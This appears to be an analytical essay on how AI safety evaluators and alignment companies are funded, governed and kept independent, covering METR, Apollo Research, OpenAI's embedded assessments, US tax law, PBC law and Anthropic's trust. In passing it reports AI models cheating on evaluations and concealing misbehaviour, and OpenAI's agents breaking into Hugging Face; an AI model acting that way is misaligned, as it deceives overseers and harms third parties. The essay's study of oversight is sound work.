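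The model also assumes that the buyer wants sound work. A developer that plans to publish the results may not want that, so readers have reason to be wary. Diamond buyers have similar doubts about sellers. Glaeser and Shleifer noted that the Gemological Institute of America, which certifies diamonds, is a nonprofit, presumably to assure buyers that sellers can't easily corrupt it. Who pays an AI evaluator, and on what terms, may matter as much as the evaluator's legal form.

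Nursing homes also make money differently. Government programmes provide about 75 per cent of the average American home's revenue, so an owner can raise profits mainly by spending less on care. Venture investors want a lab to grow and may be happy for it to spend heavily. The greater danger at an alignment company is that its researchers move from safety questions to products. Private equity firms also load the homes they buy with debt, and interest payments rose by more than 200 per cent in Gupta and colleagues' study. Startups usually have little debt, so the 11 per cent rise in deaths is almost no evidence of how venture capital affects research.

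Alignment research can also be poor because it is difficult or badly led, as Conjecture's critics thought its work was. Nonprofit status reduces one motive for doing bad work, but it does not make researchers more capable.

Even if ownership mattered as much in alignment as it does in nursing homes, researchers would struggle to detect the effect. Gupta and colleagues had data on thousands of homes and millions of patients, and could use deaths as an unambiguous measure. There are only a few dozen independent alignment groups, and experts disagree about which of their results are good.

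## Nonprofit status as a sign of independence for evaluators

A third-party evaluator is an outside organization that tests an AI developer's models or safety practices. Developers also test their own models, so an outside report is useful mainly because readers expect it to be more impartial. Most evaluators therefore describe themselves as independent. They may mean that they are charities, that the developer does not pay them or did not choose them, that they can see the evidence they need, or that they can publish without the developer's approval.

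### Five tests of independence

Legal form is the easiest sign of an evaluator's independence to check, and it shows whether anyone can own the evaluator. But an evaluator without owners may still depend on developers' fees. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that can invite someone else next time. Access also matters, because a tester who sees only the finished chatbot cannot tell how the developer trained it. And a thorough test is of little use to outsiders if the developer can stop the evaluator from reporting the result.

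The table applies these tests to five organisations. METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, test models before release. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on how outsiders should audit AI developers but does not audit them itself. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched it in January 2026.

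| Organisation | Legal form | Who pays | Who chooses it | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donors, plus a small EU contract | Developers, except for models anyone can download | Unreleased models and some internal records | Developers may review reports that use confidential information |
| Apollo Research | PBC | Clients, investors and some philanthropists | Developers | Unreleased models and, at OpenAI, some training records | Its own conclusions, but OpenAI can hold back evidence |
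| Irregular | Company | Clients, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and investors | Clients | Unreleased models | Depends on the contract |
| AVERI | Nonprofit | Donors | Nobody, as it does no audits | None needed | Free to publish its own research |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Taxpayers | The institute, if the developer agrees | Whatever developers offer | The government decides, and keeps sensitive details private |

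AVERI looks the most independent only because it does not test anyone's models. The other four need a developer's permission to see a model before release, whatever their legal form. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer listed all four as outside testers, with Irregular under its earlier name, Pattern Labs. The developer added that it had sometimes paid private consultants, but that payment never depended on what they found.

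### What METR accepts from AI developers

METR does not accept compensation for assessing the risks of AI models, according to its *Featured Research*, and has never taken funding from AI companies. It does accept access to their models and large amounts of free tokens, the units of text by which developers bill for use, and it uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes counted this free access among METR's conflicting incentives, since several developers provide it even when METR is not evaluating anything for them.

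METR has also tightened its rules on gifts. At one time it was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. Now it cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of anyone who works for a frontier AI company, according to METR's *Why donate?*

The ban does not cover people who own shares in a developer but do not work there, so METR, like Epoch, has support from funders linked to Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, two early investors in Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute, another evaluator in the table, also partly funds METR.

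METR could replace free tokens for public models by raising more money, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refused. METR's home page lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations, and marks 19 of them as partnerships with a company. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models, so evaluators can test them without permission.

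### Charging a fair price

Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite view of payment. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argued that evaluators should earn fair pay and said it generally asked the organisations it worked for to pay market value. It would not accept work if the fee depended on the result or if the work would misrepresent its research. Staff with a financial interest in a developer could not take part in evaluating that developer.

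A fee has some advantages over free access. The contract states how much the evaluator gets, and an evaluator with several paying clients can afford to lose one. A developer that pays the full price is also less likely to see the work as a favour it can withdraw. But the evaluator still wants the next contract and, unlike an unpaid evaluator, may need it to pay salaries.

Apollo also refused grants and investments from organisations it evaluated or expected to evaluate. It published this rule while it was still a project of a charity, and the rule matters more now that Apollo is a PBC with shares to sell. Goodfire has no such separation. Anthropic is one of its investors, and in November 2026 Goodfire agreed to work inside OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had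 considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. That price would be at least four times the value investors put on Goodfire in February.

Goodfire's refusal suggests that its founders did not simply want the highest price, but they, or whoever controls the company later, could accept the next offer. Developers could hire METR's staff, but they cannot acquire METR by buying its shares, because a charity has none. This is the clearest protection that nonprofit status gives an evaluator, and it holds whether or not nonprofit managers are more honest.

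### Permission to publish

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows that nonprofit status alone does little to establish an evaluator's independence. METR (2026) worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the published summary. Both sides informally understood that the review was for confidential information, not for METR's conclusions on risk. METR said it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review.

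METR could freely publish anything that relied only on public information, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* had similarly described the group's early work with developers as informal pilots without formal commitments on access.

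OpenAI did not block an unflattering report from METR, which said that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating on METR's tests than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR also mentioned incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. This is some evidence that OpenAI kept to the informal understanding, although a developer has less reason to block criticism of a fault than a conclusion that its model is too dangerous to release.

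Government evaluators also depend on access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had been unable to verify whether the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. OpenAI said its outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards blocked every verified serious attempt to misuse the model for hacking. The institute took no money from OpenAI and answered to ministers, but it could not check this claim.

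### Testing in US tax law

An American evaluator that wants to be a charity also has to convince the IRS that its work is more than routine commercial testing. In 1968 the IRS refused to exempt a nonprofit that mainly ran clinical tests of drugs for pharmaceutical companies. The companies needed the results before they could sell the drugs, and the agency considered the tests a normal part of the companies' business.

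METR is on safer ground than that nonprofit because it develops new methods, charges developers nothing and publishes its findings.

Section 501(c)(3) also lists testing for public safety as a separate purpose. The regulations give the example of testing whether electrical goods are safe to use. An organisation that does only public safety testing can be exempt from income tax, and the Code does not treat it as a private foundation even if it has few sources of funding. But Congress left this purpose out of the section on deductions, so donors generally cannot deduct their gifts.

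A $1 million gift to METR costs a donor who can claim the largest deduction about $650,000 after tax. The same gift to an organisation that only tests for public safety costs the full $1 million. A private foundation must also exercise expenditure responsibility when it gives to such an organisation, and a cautious lawyer would want evidence that the money paid for scientific or educational work. Public safety testing status therefore suits an organisation funded by fees better than one that needs donations.

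Testing for public safety might not include tests done before release. In the 1968 ruling, the IRS also found that the drug tests were not testing for public safety, because a drug awaiting approval was not yet a consumer product. The IRS could make the same objection to tests of an unreleased AI model. The comparison is weaker when the developer's staff already use the model, because it can cause harm from inside the company.

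### Underwriters Laboratories

The public-safety purpose exists largely because of Underwriters Laboratories (UL). William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who were worried about the new electric lights. UL was a nonprofit, but manufacturers paid it to test their products and let them carry its mark. In 1943 a federal appeals court ruled that UL was not exempt from income tax, because its testing mainly served the businesses that used it. Congress added testing for public safety to the list of exempt purposes in 1954.

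UL's mark became common on American electrical goods even though manufacturers paid UL to test their products. Insurers, shops and building inspectors relied on the mark, so it would have been of little use to manufacturers if those groups had not trusted it. Insurers also lost money when a faulty product caused a fire. AI evaluation has few outsiders who both lose money when a test is wrong and can refuse a product that has not passed. If insurers or large customers began to insist on outside tests, an evaluator paid by the developer would have more reason to be strict.

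UL, a nonprofit, moved its commercial testing into a for-profit subsidiary in 2012, and manufacturers still pay for the tests. In April 2024 the nonprofit sold some of its shares in the subsidiary, now called UL Solutions, on the New York Stock Exchange for about $946 million and kept voting control. The nonprofit still has a public purpose, but the value of its remaining shares depends on manufacturers buying tests.

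The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, recognises laboratories that may certify equipment used at work. Its rules require a laboratory to be independent of the manufacturers and of the employers who use the equipment, but do not require it to be a nonprofit. Several of UL's competitors are for-profit companies. OSHA checks their procedures and can withdraw recognition, which gives them a reason not to pass unsafe products.

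### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A randomised trial in India gives better evidence on how the terms of an audit affect its honesty. The state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, describes how they worked with the state regulator to change this system for some of the plants.

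The trial included 473 plants and ran for two years. The researchers picked about half of them at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one. They then changed several things at once for the first group:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plant could not threaten to withhold it.
- Other technicians visited a random sample of plants soon afterwards and repeated the measurements.
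- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in factory smoke, but the figure was 59 per cent in the repeat measurements. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors were inventing numbers that would pass.

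Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the dirtiest plants accounting for most of the fall. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at plants in the new one, so the improvement was not simply a result of choosing more honest auditors.

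This is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can matter a great deal. The trial did not compare nonprofit auditors with companies, so it cannot show that legal form makes no difference. But it shows that people can change their reports when the terms of their work change, even while working for the same employer. An evaluator that becomes a charity but still depends on the developer for its next invitation has made only some of the changes tested in the trial.

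The researchers also made all their changes together, so nobody can tell from the results how much each one contributed. The fixed fee was higher than many plants had been paying, and random assignment alone might do little if auditors were paid too poorly to take proper measurements.

AI evaluations are also harder to check than pollution audits. A technician can measure smoke from the same chimney twice, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model tends to deceive its users. A second team could still repeat a sample of an evaluator's tests if the developer kept the same version of the model available. Gujarat's regulator could also require every plant to accept an audit and close plants that broke the rules, whereas most AI developers let evaluators in voluntarily and could refuse one they did not choose.

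### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, and Apollo Research and Goodfire are public benefit corporations.

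Apollo agreed to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether tests or internal use revealed such behaviour, and whether OpenAI would notice it. Apollo can see some code, training data and earlier versions of models. But its access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically impractical.

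Apollo plans two public reports and can reach its own conclusions in them. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but the terms explicitly rule out requests made just because a finding is unfavourable. This makes them stronger than the informal understanding METR had in June. If evidence is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions, but readers who cannot see the evidence will still have to trust Apollo.

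Conversations with staff are more restricted. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. If, for example, an approved engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a warning about a model, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits the report.

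Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. She thought interviews were important because staff can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI replied that there were not yet established standards for embedded assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected the arrangements to deepen.

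The other assessors' terms do not correspond to their legal forms. METR can set its own priorities, within agreed limits, when it looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. Transluce may use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

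Goodfire, a PBC, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He was pleased that OpenAI had chosen credible assessors but concluded that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise. His conclusion seems right, since an ordinary employee does not need the company's approval to talk to most colleagues.

OpenAI has good reasons to limit access. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, though it did not believe they had reached anything sensitive. An outside group with a few dozen staff could be an easier target than OpenAI, and anyone who stole an unreleased model could do a lot of damage. Having assessors work on OpenAI's premises reduces this risk but has no bearing on which employees they may meet,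 so security explains only some of the restrictions.

### Independence in laws and voluntary agreements

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also presented the pilots as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. President Trump and six technology companies signed the accord in September 2026, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI counts work by Apollo and Goodfire towards its commitments, so it evidently does not think the accord reserves assessments for nonprofits.

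AB 1405, a 2025 California bill, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also collect reports of misconduct. The bill's definition of an auditor includes partnerships and corporations. A register could help developers avoid unqualified auditors, but it would not stop them from choosing the most agreeable registered auditor.

An early version of another California bill, SB 813, would have let the attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models. Developers with certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. Such a scheme would give developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, and certifiers would have a reason to compete by being lenient, as in Gujarat before the trial. A nonprofit that relied on certification fees would face the same pressure. The state would need to check certifiers' work, for example by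 having another team repeat some of their tests, and remove certifiers that passed dangerous models.

Evaluators have also tried to set rules for themselves. METR, Transluce and several other groups formed the AI Evaluator Forum in late 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. A shared standard makes it easier for one evaluator to refuse poor terms, because a developer cannot simply offer them to another member. The standard has less effect on developers that are willing to hire an evaluator outside the forum.

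### Whether grants can pay for enough evaluators

The main practical argument for making evaluators for-profit is that there could then be many more of them. Donors must decide each year whether to give more, while a company's income grows if more developers buy its tests. A company can also offer shares to researchers who would otherwise join an AI developer. Barnes said that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree, especially as AI companies raised their pay.

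Grants have since grown quickly. In August 2026 METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is about five times its 2024 income and nearly as much as Irregular raised from investors in 2025, although donors may pay METR's commitments over several years.

Philanthropy could plausibly fund close scrutiny of the few developers that matter most, provided that enough qualified people wanted the jobs. Keeping a team of six inside each of five large developers all year would take 30 people. If each person cost $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the teams would cost roughly $15 million a year. METR's $71 million could fund them for nearly five years if METR did nothing else.

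More money would not solve every shortage. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones reported that they had two days at OpenAI's offices at first and six in total. They had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgment than human researchers. A larger team could have read more of it, but only with OpenAI's permission.

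Routine testing is harder to fund through donations. If hundreds of companies needed a standard check before each release, donors would be paying those companies' ordinary business expenses, and a charity that did mostly this work could lose its tax exemption. Fees from the companies would be a fairer source of funding. A for-profit tester could do the work well if someone other than the customer assigned and checked it.

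Developers could also fund evaluations without hiring the evaluators themselves. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropic support is unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, would provide the initial funding and bring the members together.

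If five developers each paid $3 million a year, the fund could cover the 30 evaluators in the calculation above, and no single developer could punish a harsh report by cancelling a contract. But the developers would all still benefit from lenient evaluators. To get closer to the Gujarat system, they would have to give up control over who received the money and accept whichever evaluator the fund sent them. The fund could then assign nonprofits and companies on the same terms and have each check some of the other's work.

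## What a public benefit corporation promises, and who can enforce it

Apollo Research and Goodfire, two of the four groups that OpenAI admitted as assessors, are public benefit corporations (PBCs). Delaware law gives a PBC's directors some duty to consider the public benefit, but only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and most shareholders bought their shares to make money.

### The named benefit and the duty to balance

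Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in August 2013, according to Practical Law (2020). A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The Delaware Code defines this as a good effect, or a reduction in a bad one, on people or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Its examples include scientific, educational and technological effects, so almost any AI company could find a purpose that qualifies.

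The statute does not require the purpose to be precise. A lab could promise to advance AI safety, or to publish every safety test within 90 days. A shareholder would find it much easier to prove that the lab had broken the second promise. Founders can reasonably prefer the first, because they cannot foresee what their research will need in five years.

The directors must balance the company's public benefit against the interests of shareholders and others, but the law does not specify how much weight each should get. A court will accept their decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A board that studied the risks of a new product would probably pass this test whether it then spent 2 per cent of its budget on safety or 60 per cent.

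Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in these decisions. A founder with $50 million in shares may therefore vote on whether to give up a profitable contract for the sake of safety.

Directors also face little risk of paying damages. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse them from paying for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or those made in bad faith. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director's failure to meet the balancing requirement doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director has no conflict of interest. A shareholder who won such a case might get a court order but would usually get no money.

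### Reports and certificates

At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must cover the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. Because the directors both choose the standards and assess the results, an alignment company that measured progress by the number of papers it published could report success in a year when it dropped its most important project.

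The company does not have to publish the statement, and the PBC provisions set no penalty for failing to send one. Its charter or bylaws can require more, such as yearly statements, publication or the use of an outside standard. An alignment company could use them to require regular assessments of its work by another safety group. Outsiders would learn much more from these assessments than from the company's own account.

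People often confuse PBC status with the B Corp certificate. B Lab, a private nonprofit, awards the certificate for a fee to companies that pass its assessment of how they treat workers, customers, communities and the environment. It certifies companies of many legal forms and in many countries, and it can withdraw a certificate without affecting a company's legal status. It expects companies to change their legal duties where the law allows. The online marketplace Etsy gave up its certificate in 2017 because it did not want to become a PBC. Neither the certificate nor PBC status is evidence that a company does good alignment research.

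### Who can go to court

Directors of a PBC owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Suppose a hospital relies on a PBC's faulty test for deceptive behaviour when it installs an AI model, and the model harms patients. The hospital might sue for breach of contract and the patients for negligence, as they could with any company, but none of them could sue the directors for neglecting the company's mission. A researcher whose safety project the board cancels has no claim under the PBC rules either, even if she joined the company to work on it.

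A state attorney general can act when a charity's board betrays its purpose, but the PBC provisions create no similar role. Only shareholders who own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares, alone or together, can enforce the duty to balance. In the invented lab with 12 million shares, that is 240,000 shares, worth $600,000 at the investors' price. The researcher with options on 60,000 shares would have to buy them and then find three colleagues who had each bought as many.

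The threshold for a company listed on a national stock exchange is 2 per cent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic, another PBC, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives the price as $83 a share, so a holder of about 24,100 shares would qualify at that price. A 2 per cent stake would have cost about $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation investors expected.

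A rich donor who cared about AI safety could buy the right to sue Anthropic's directors fairly cheaply. For a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, she would generally have to own the shares when the board made the decision she was challenging, so she could not wait for a scandal before buying them. She would also have to show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or wholly unreasonable.

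### Dropping the status

Delaware used to make it hard for a company to give up PBC status. Holders of two thirds of the shares had to agree, and shareholders who objected could, in many cases, ask a court to value their shares and make the company buy them. The state removed both rules in 2020. A PBC can now become an ordinary company through a normal charter amendment, which the board proposes and holders of a majority of the votes approve.

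The founders and staff of the invented lab own two thirds of the shares. If the lab sells 20 per cent of itself in another round, their holding falls to 53 per cent. Under the old rule, the investors could then have stopped the lab from dropping its status. Under the present rule, the founders and staff could drop it over the investors' objections, unless the investors' preferred shares carry a veto. For a safety company, the greater danger is probably that investors gain a majority of the votes, because they could then drop the status over the founders' and staff's objections if the board agreed.

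The 2020 change also made it easier to become a PBC. Veeva Systems, a software company that had gone public as an ordinary corporation, converted in 2021, as La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* noted. Founders who want a stronger commitment can write a higher voting threshold for dropping the public benefit into the charter. If that threshold is 80 per cent, shareholders also need 80 per cent of the votes to remove it.

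Outsiders may not notice when a private company gives up its public benefit status. CNBC reported in August 2025 that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had done so by May 2024. xAI was a Nevada company, so Delaware's rules did not apply to it. The change was in Nevada's company register, but few people check registers for this.

### Mission seats at Apollo and Luthien

Some alignment companies have added their own safeguards, such as a mission seat, which is a board seat for an independent director who may put the organisation's mission first. Apollo Research has reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for such directors, who must be independent of both the company and its funders. The first such director is Daniel Kokotajlo. He refused to sign OpenAI's non-criticism agreement when he thought it could cost him most of his family's wealth, which is better evidence of his independence than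 any description of the seat.

Apollo's board had three seats when it announced the plan, so the other two directors could outvote Kokotajlo if they agreed. With six seats and two mission directors, all four of the others would have to agree to outvote them, since three votes out of six are not a majority. Mission directors can therefore block a decision only if at least one other director votes with them. Delaware lets a charter give some directors more votes than others, but Apollo did not mention doing this.

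Apollo also did not explain in its announcement who appoints the mission directors or who can remove them. In most Delaware companies, the shareholders who elect a director can dismiss him without giving a reason. If the founders and investors elect Kokotajlo in the ordinary way, they could replace him with someone who is equally independent on paper but more likely to agree with them. A charter could prevent this by having an outside body choose the mission directors.

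New investors often ask for a board seat and changes to the charter, so a mission seat lasts through a funding round only if the founders insist on keeping it. Apollo was in a good position to insist in January, because more investors wanted to join its first round than it could take. A company running out of money would find it harder to insist. A buyer that acquires the whole company can choose a new board on the day the sale closes. Apollo has said it is still working on further safeguards.

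Luthien, a small AI safety company that moved from nonprofit to PBC status in early 2026, has gone further in its charter, which provides for a director elected by a separate "Mission Guardian Entity" rather than by the founders. But Luthien has postponed the appointment without setting a deadline, and until a guardian exists, nobody outside the company can object if the founders and investors delete the seat. Luthien wants to adapt the arrangement as it grows, which is reasonable for a company with two founders, but the best time to fill the seat is before a large investor has a view on who should hold it.

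### Shares with extra votes

Luthien's founders also hold Class B shares with seven times the usual votes, which they say protect the mission through early funding rounds. If the founders of the invented lab owned all 8 million of the original shares on these terms, they would have 56 million votes against the investors' 4 million. They would keep a majority of the votes as long as they owned more than one eighth of the company. If the lab sold a 20 per cent stake in each new round, they would keep control through seven more rounds and lose it in the eighth.

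Investors can limit the power founders get from extra votes through contracts and preferred shares, for example with a veto on selling the company. Without such limits, extra votes protect founders from being outvoted more reliably than a single mission seat does. But as at Conjecture, those votes do not protect the mission from the founders. Luthien's two founders have signed pledges to support the mission, but the company has not said who could enforce the pledges.

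A mission director whom the founders cannot dismiss would check the founders, while founders whom investors cannot outvote would check the investors. A company with both protections is safer than a company with only one, provided that someone has filled the mission director's seat.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has the most elaborate version of this combination. In 2023 it set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of five trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements should insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect a gradually increasing number of directors (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Conjecture's critics had similarly proposed that year that control should pass to an independent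 board after a set event.

The trustees elect their own successors, and each serves for one year at a time. New funding rounds could not dilute the trust's power, because its right to fill board seats does not depend on its percentage of the shares. But the trust did not always use that power. Shortly before the listing, the LessWrong user loops examined the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). The trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been empty since May. That left three directors on each side, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, able to break most ties.

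Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October for its stock-market listing, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with limits | No |
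| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' single Class F share keeps 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote however many shares Anthropic sells. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority decides, four founders could control every general shareholder vote.

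The trust's majority on the board depends on a seventh director whom it cannot choose alone. The trust elects three directors directly, and the other shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect three. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust nominates the seventh, but the company cannot appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are likely to control that committee, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on it. The trust could therefore replace three directors on its own but would need the committee's consent to replace a fourth.

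The trust also has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive or stop the release of a model, and can only choose directors who might do so. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen an explicit rule leaving such decisions to the board. He called the choice of five trustees a gamble on their character. The founders helped pick the first trustees, which may have produced trustees who understood the mission or trustees inclined to agree with the founders.

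#### How the trust can lose its power

Before the listing, converting the trust's shares into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. The trust agreement was private. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement, but it did not publish the percentages required.

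Stokel-Walker thought the new structure would be very difficult to change because several parties must agree. Mowshowitz, reviewing the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders could overrule the trust if employees sided with them. Both can be right. Employees' votes in Class E depend almost entirely on the shares they have pledged to charity, so the employees with the most votes would be those who had pledged the most. They might be more sympathetic to the mission than other shareholders, but they also work for the founders.

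The founders' share will lapse when enough founders have left, and the employees' special shares will lapse with it. The trust would then become the most powerful body in the company. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile investor could not replace it all at once. Anthropic's filing also covers the possibility that the trust's shares end up with someone who does not support its mission. The directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, although these leave them a great deal of discretion.

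Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon business opportunities because of its public purpose, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the document uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times but also states that Anthropic cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose. Both warnings make it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company misled them, whether it puts safety or profit first.

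### A safety result that could cost a contract

Suppose the invented lab is a Delaware PBC whose charter names safer AI as its public benefit. Its board has three members: a founder, an investor and a mission director. An AI developer pays the lab $1 million a year for testing, enough to employ four of its 25 staff. In a separate project, a researcher at the lab studies a public version of the developer's model and finds that it hides its mistakes from users. The contract lets the lab publish the result, but the developer has made clear that it will not renew the contract if the lab does.

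The law permits the directors to publish the research or to withhold it for a year. If they read it, discuss who might be harmed and vote to publish, an investor who sues over the lost contract will almost certainly lose. A shareholder who sues for the sake of the mission will probably also lose if the directors vote to withhold the research after the same discussion. The directors could say that they needed the money from the contract for other safety work, and a sensible person might agree.

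If the investor's fund also owns a large stake in the developer, he has a conflict of interest and loses the protection that the statute gives to disinterested directors. He should step aside from the vote, which would leave the founder and the mission director to decide. Small alignment companies could easily face this problem, because AI developers and their backers also invest in safety companies.

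The mission director can insist on seeing the full result, ask the company to delay publication rather than withhold the result, and have his objections recorded in the minutes. If the founder is unsure, the mission director's argument may decide the matter. If the founder and the investor both want to withhold the result, they outvote him two to one. He cannot then publish it himself, because directors have to keep the company's secrets. He can resign, and people in the field would probably guess that something was wrong even if he could not explain it.

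The lab could give him more power in advance, for example through a charter that requires his consent before the board withholds a safety result for commercial reasons. The founder and the investor would then have to persuade him instead of outvoting him, though lawyers might argue about which reasons were commercial.

The founders and staff, with two thirds of the votes, can replace directors whose choice they think was wrong. The investors, with one third, cannot, though any of them with 240,000 shares could sue. Neither the public nor the researcher can do anything under the PBC rules. Users who later suffered losses would have to rely on ordinary consumer or negligence law, probably against the developer.

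A foundation might be in the strongest position if it had given the lab a grant or bought its shares on the written condition that the lab publish its safety results. It could then sue for breach of contract without owning 2 per cent of the shares, and it would have to prove only that the lab had broken its promise, not that the board had been unreasonable.

### Critics and defenders of the form

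Critics of PBCs point first to weak enforcement. Only shareholders can sue, and they often gain when directors neglect the mission. The board writes the standards it reports against, and a majority of shareholders can drop the status. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) thought Anthropic had wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

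Being a PBC also affects everyday decisions less than the name suggests. Courts rarely second-guess an ordinary company's board for giving up a contract, as long as the directors can say that honesty will help the company in the long run, so the board in the example could have published the result even if the company were not a PBC.

Defenders of the public benefit corporation (PBC) have a better case when someone offers to buy the company. Once the directors of an ordinary Delaware company decide to sell it for cash, courts expect them to seek the best price they can reasonably get. In Ortutay's article, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above what the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought him the wrong owner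 for a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have given weight to other interests.

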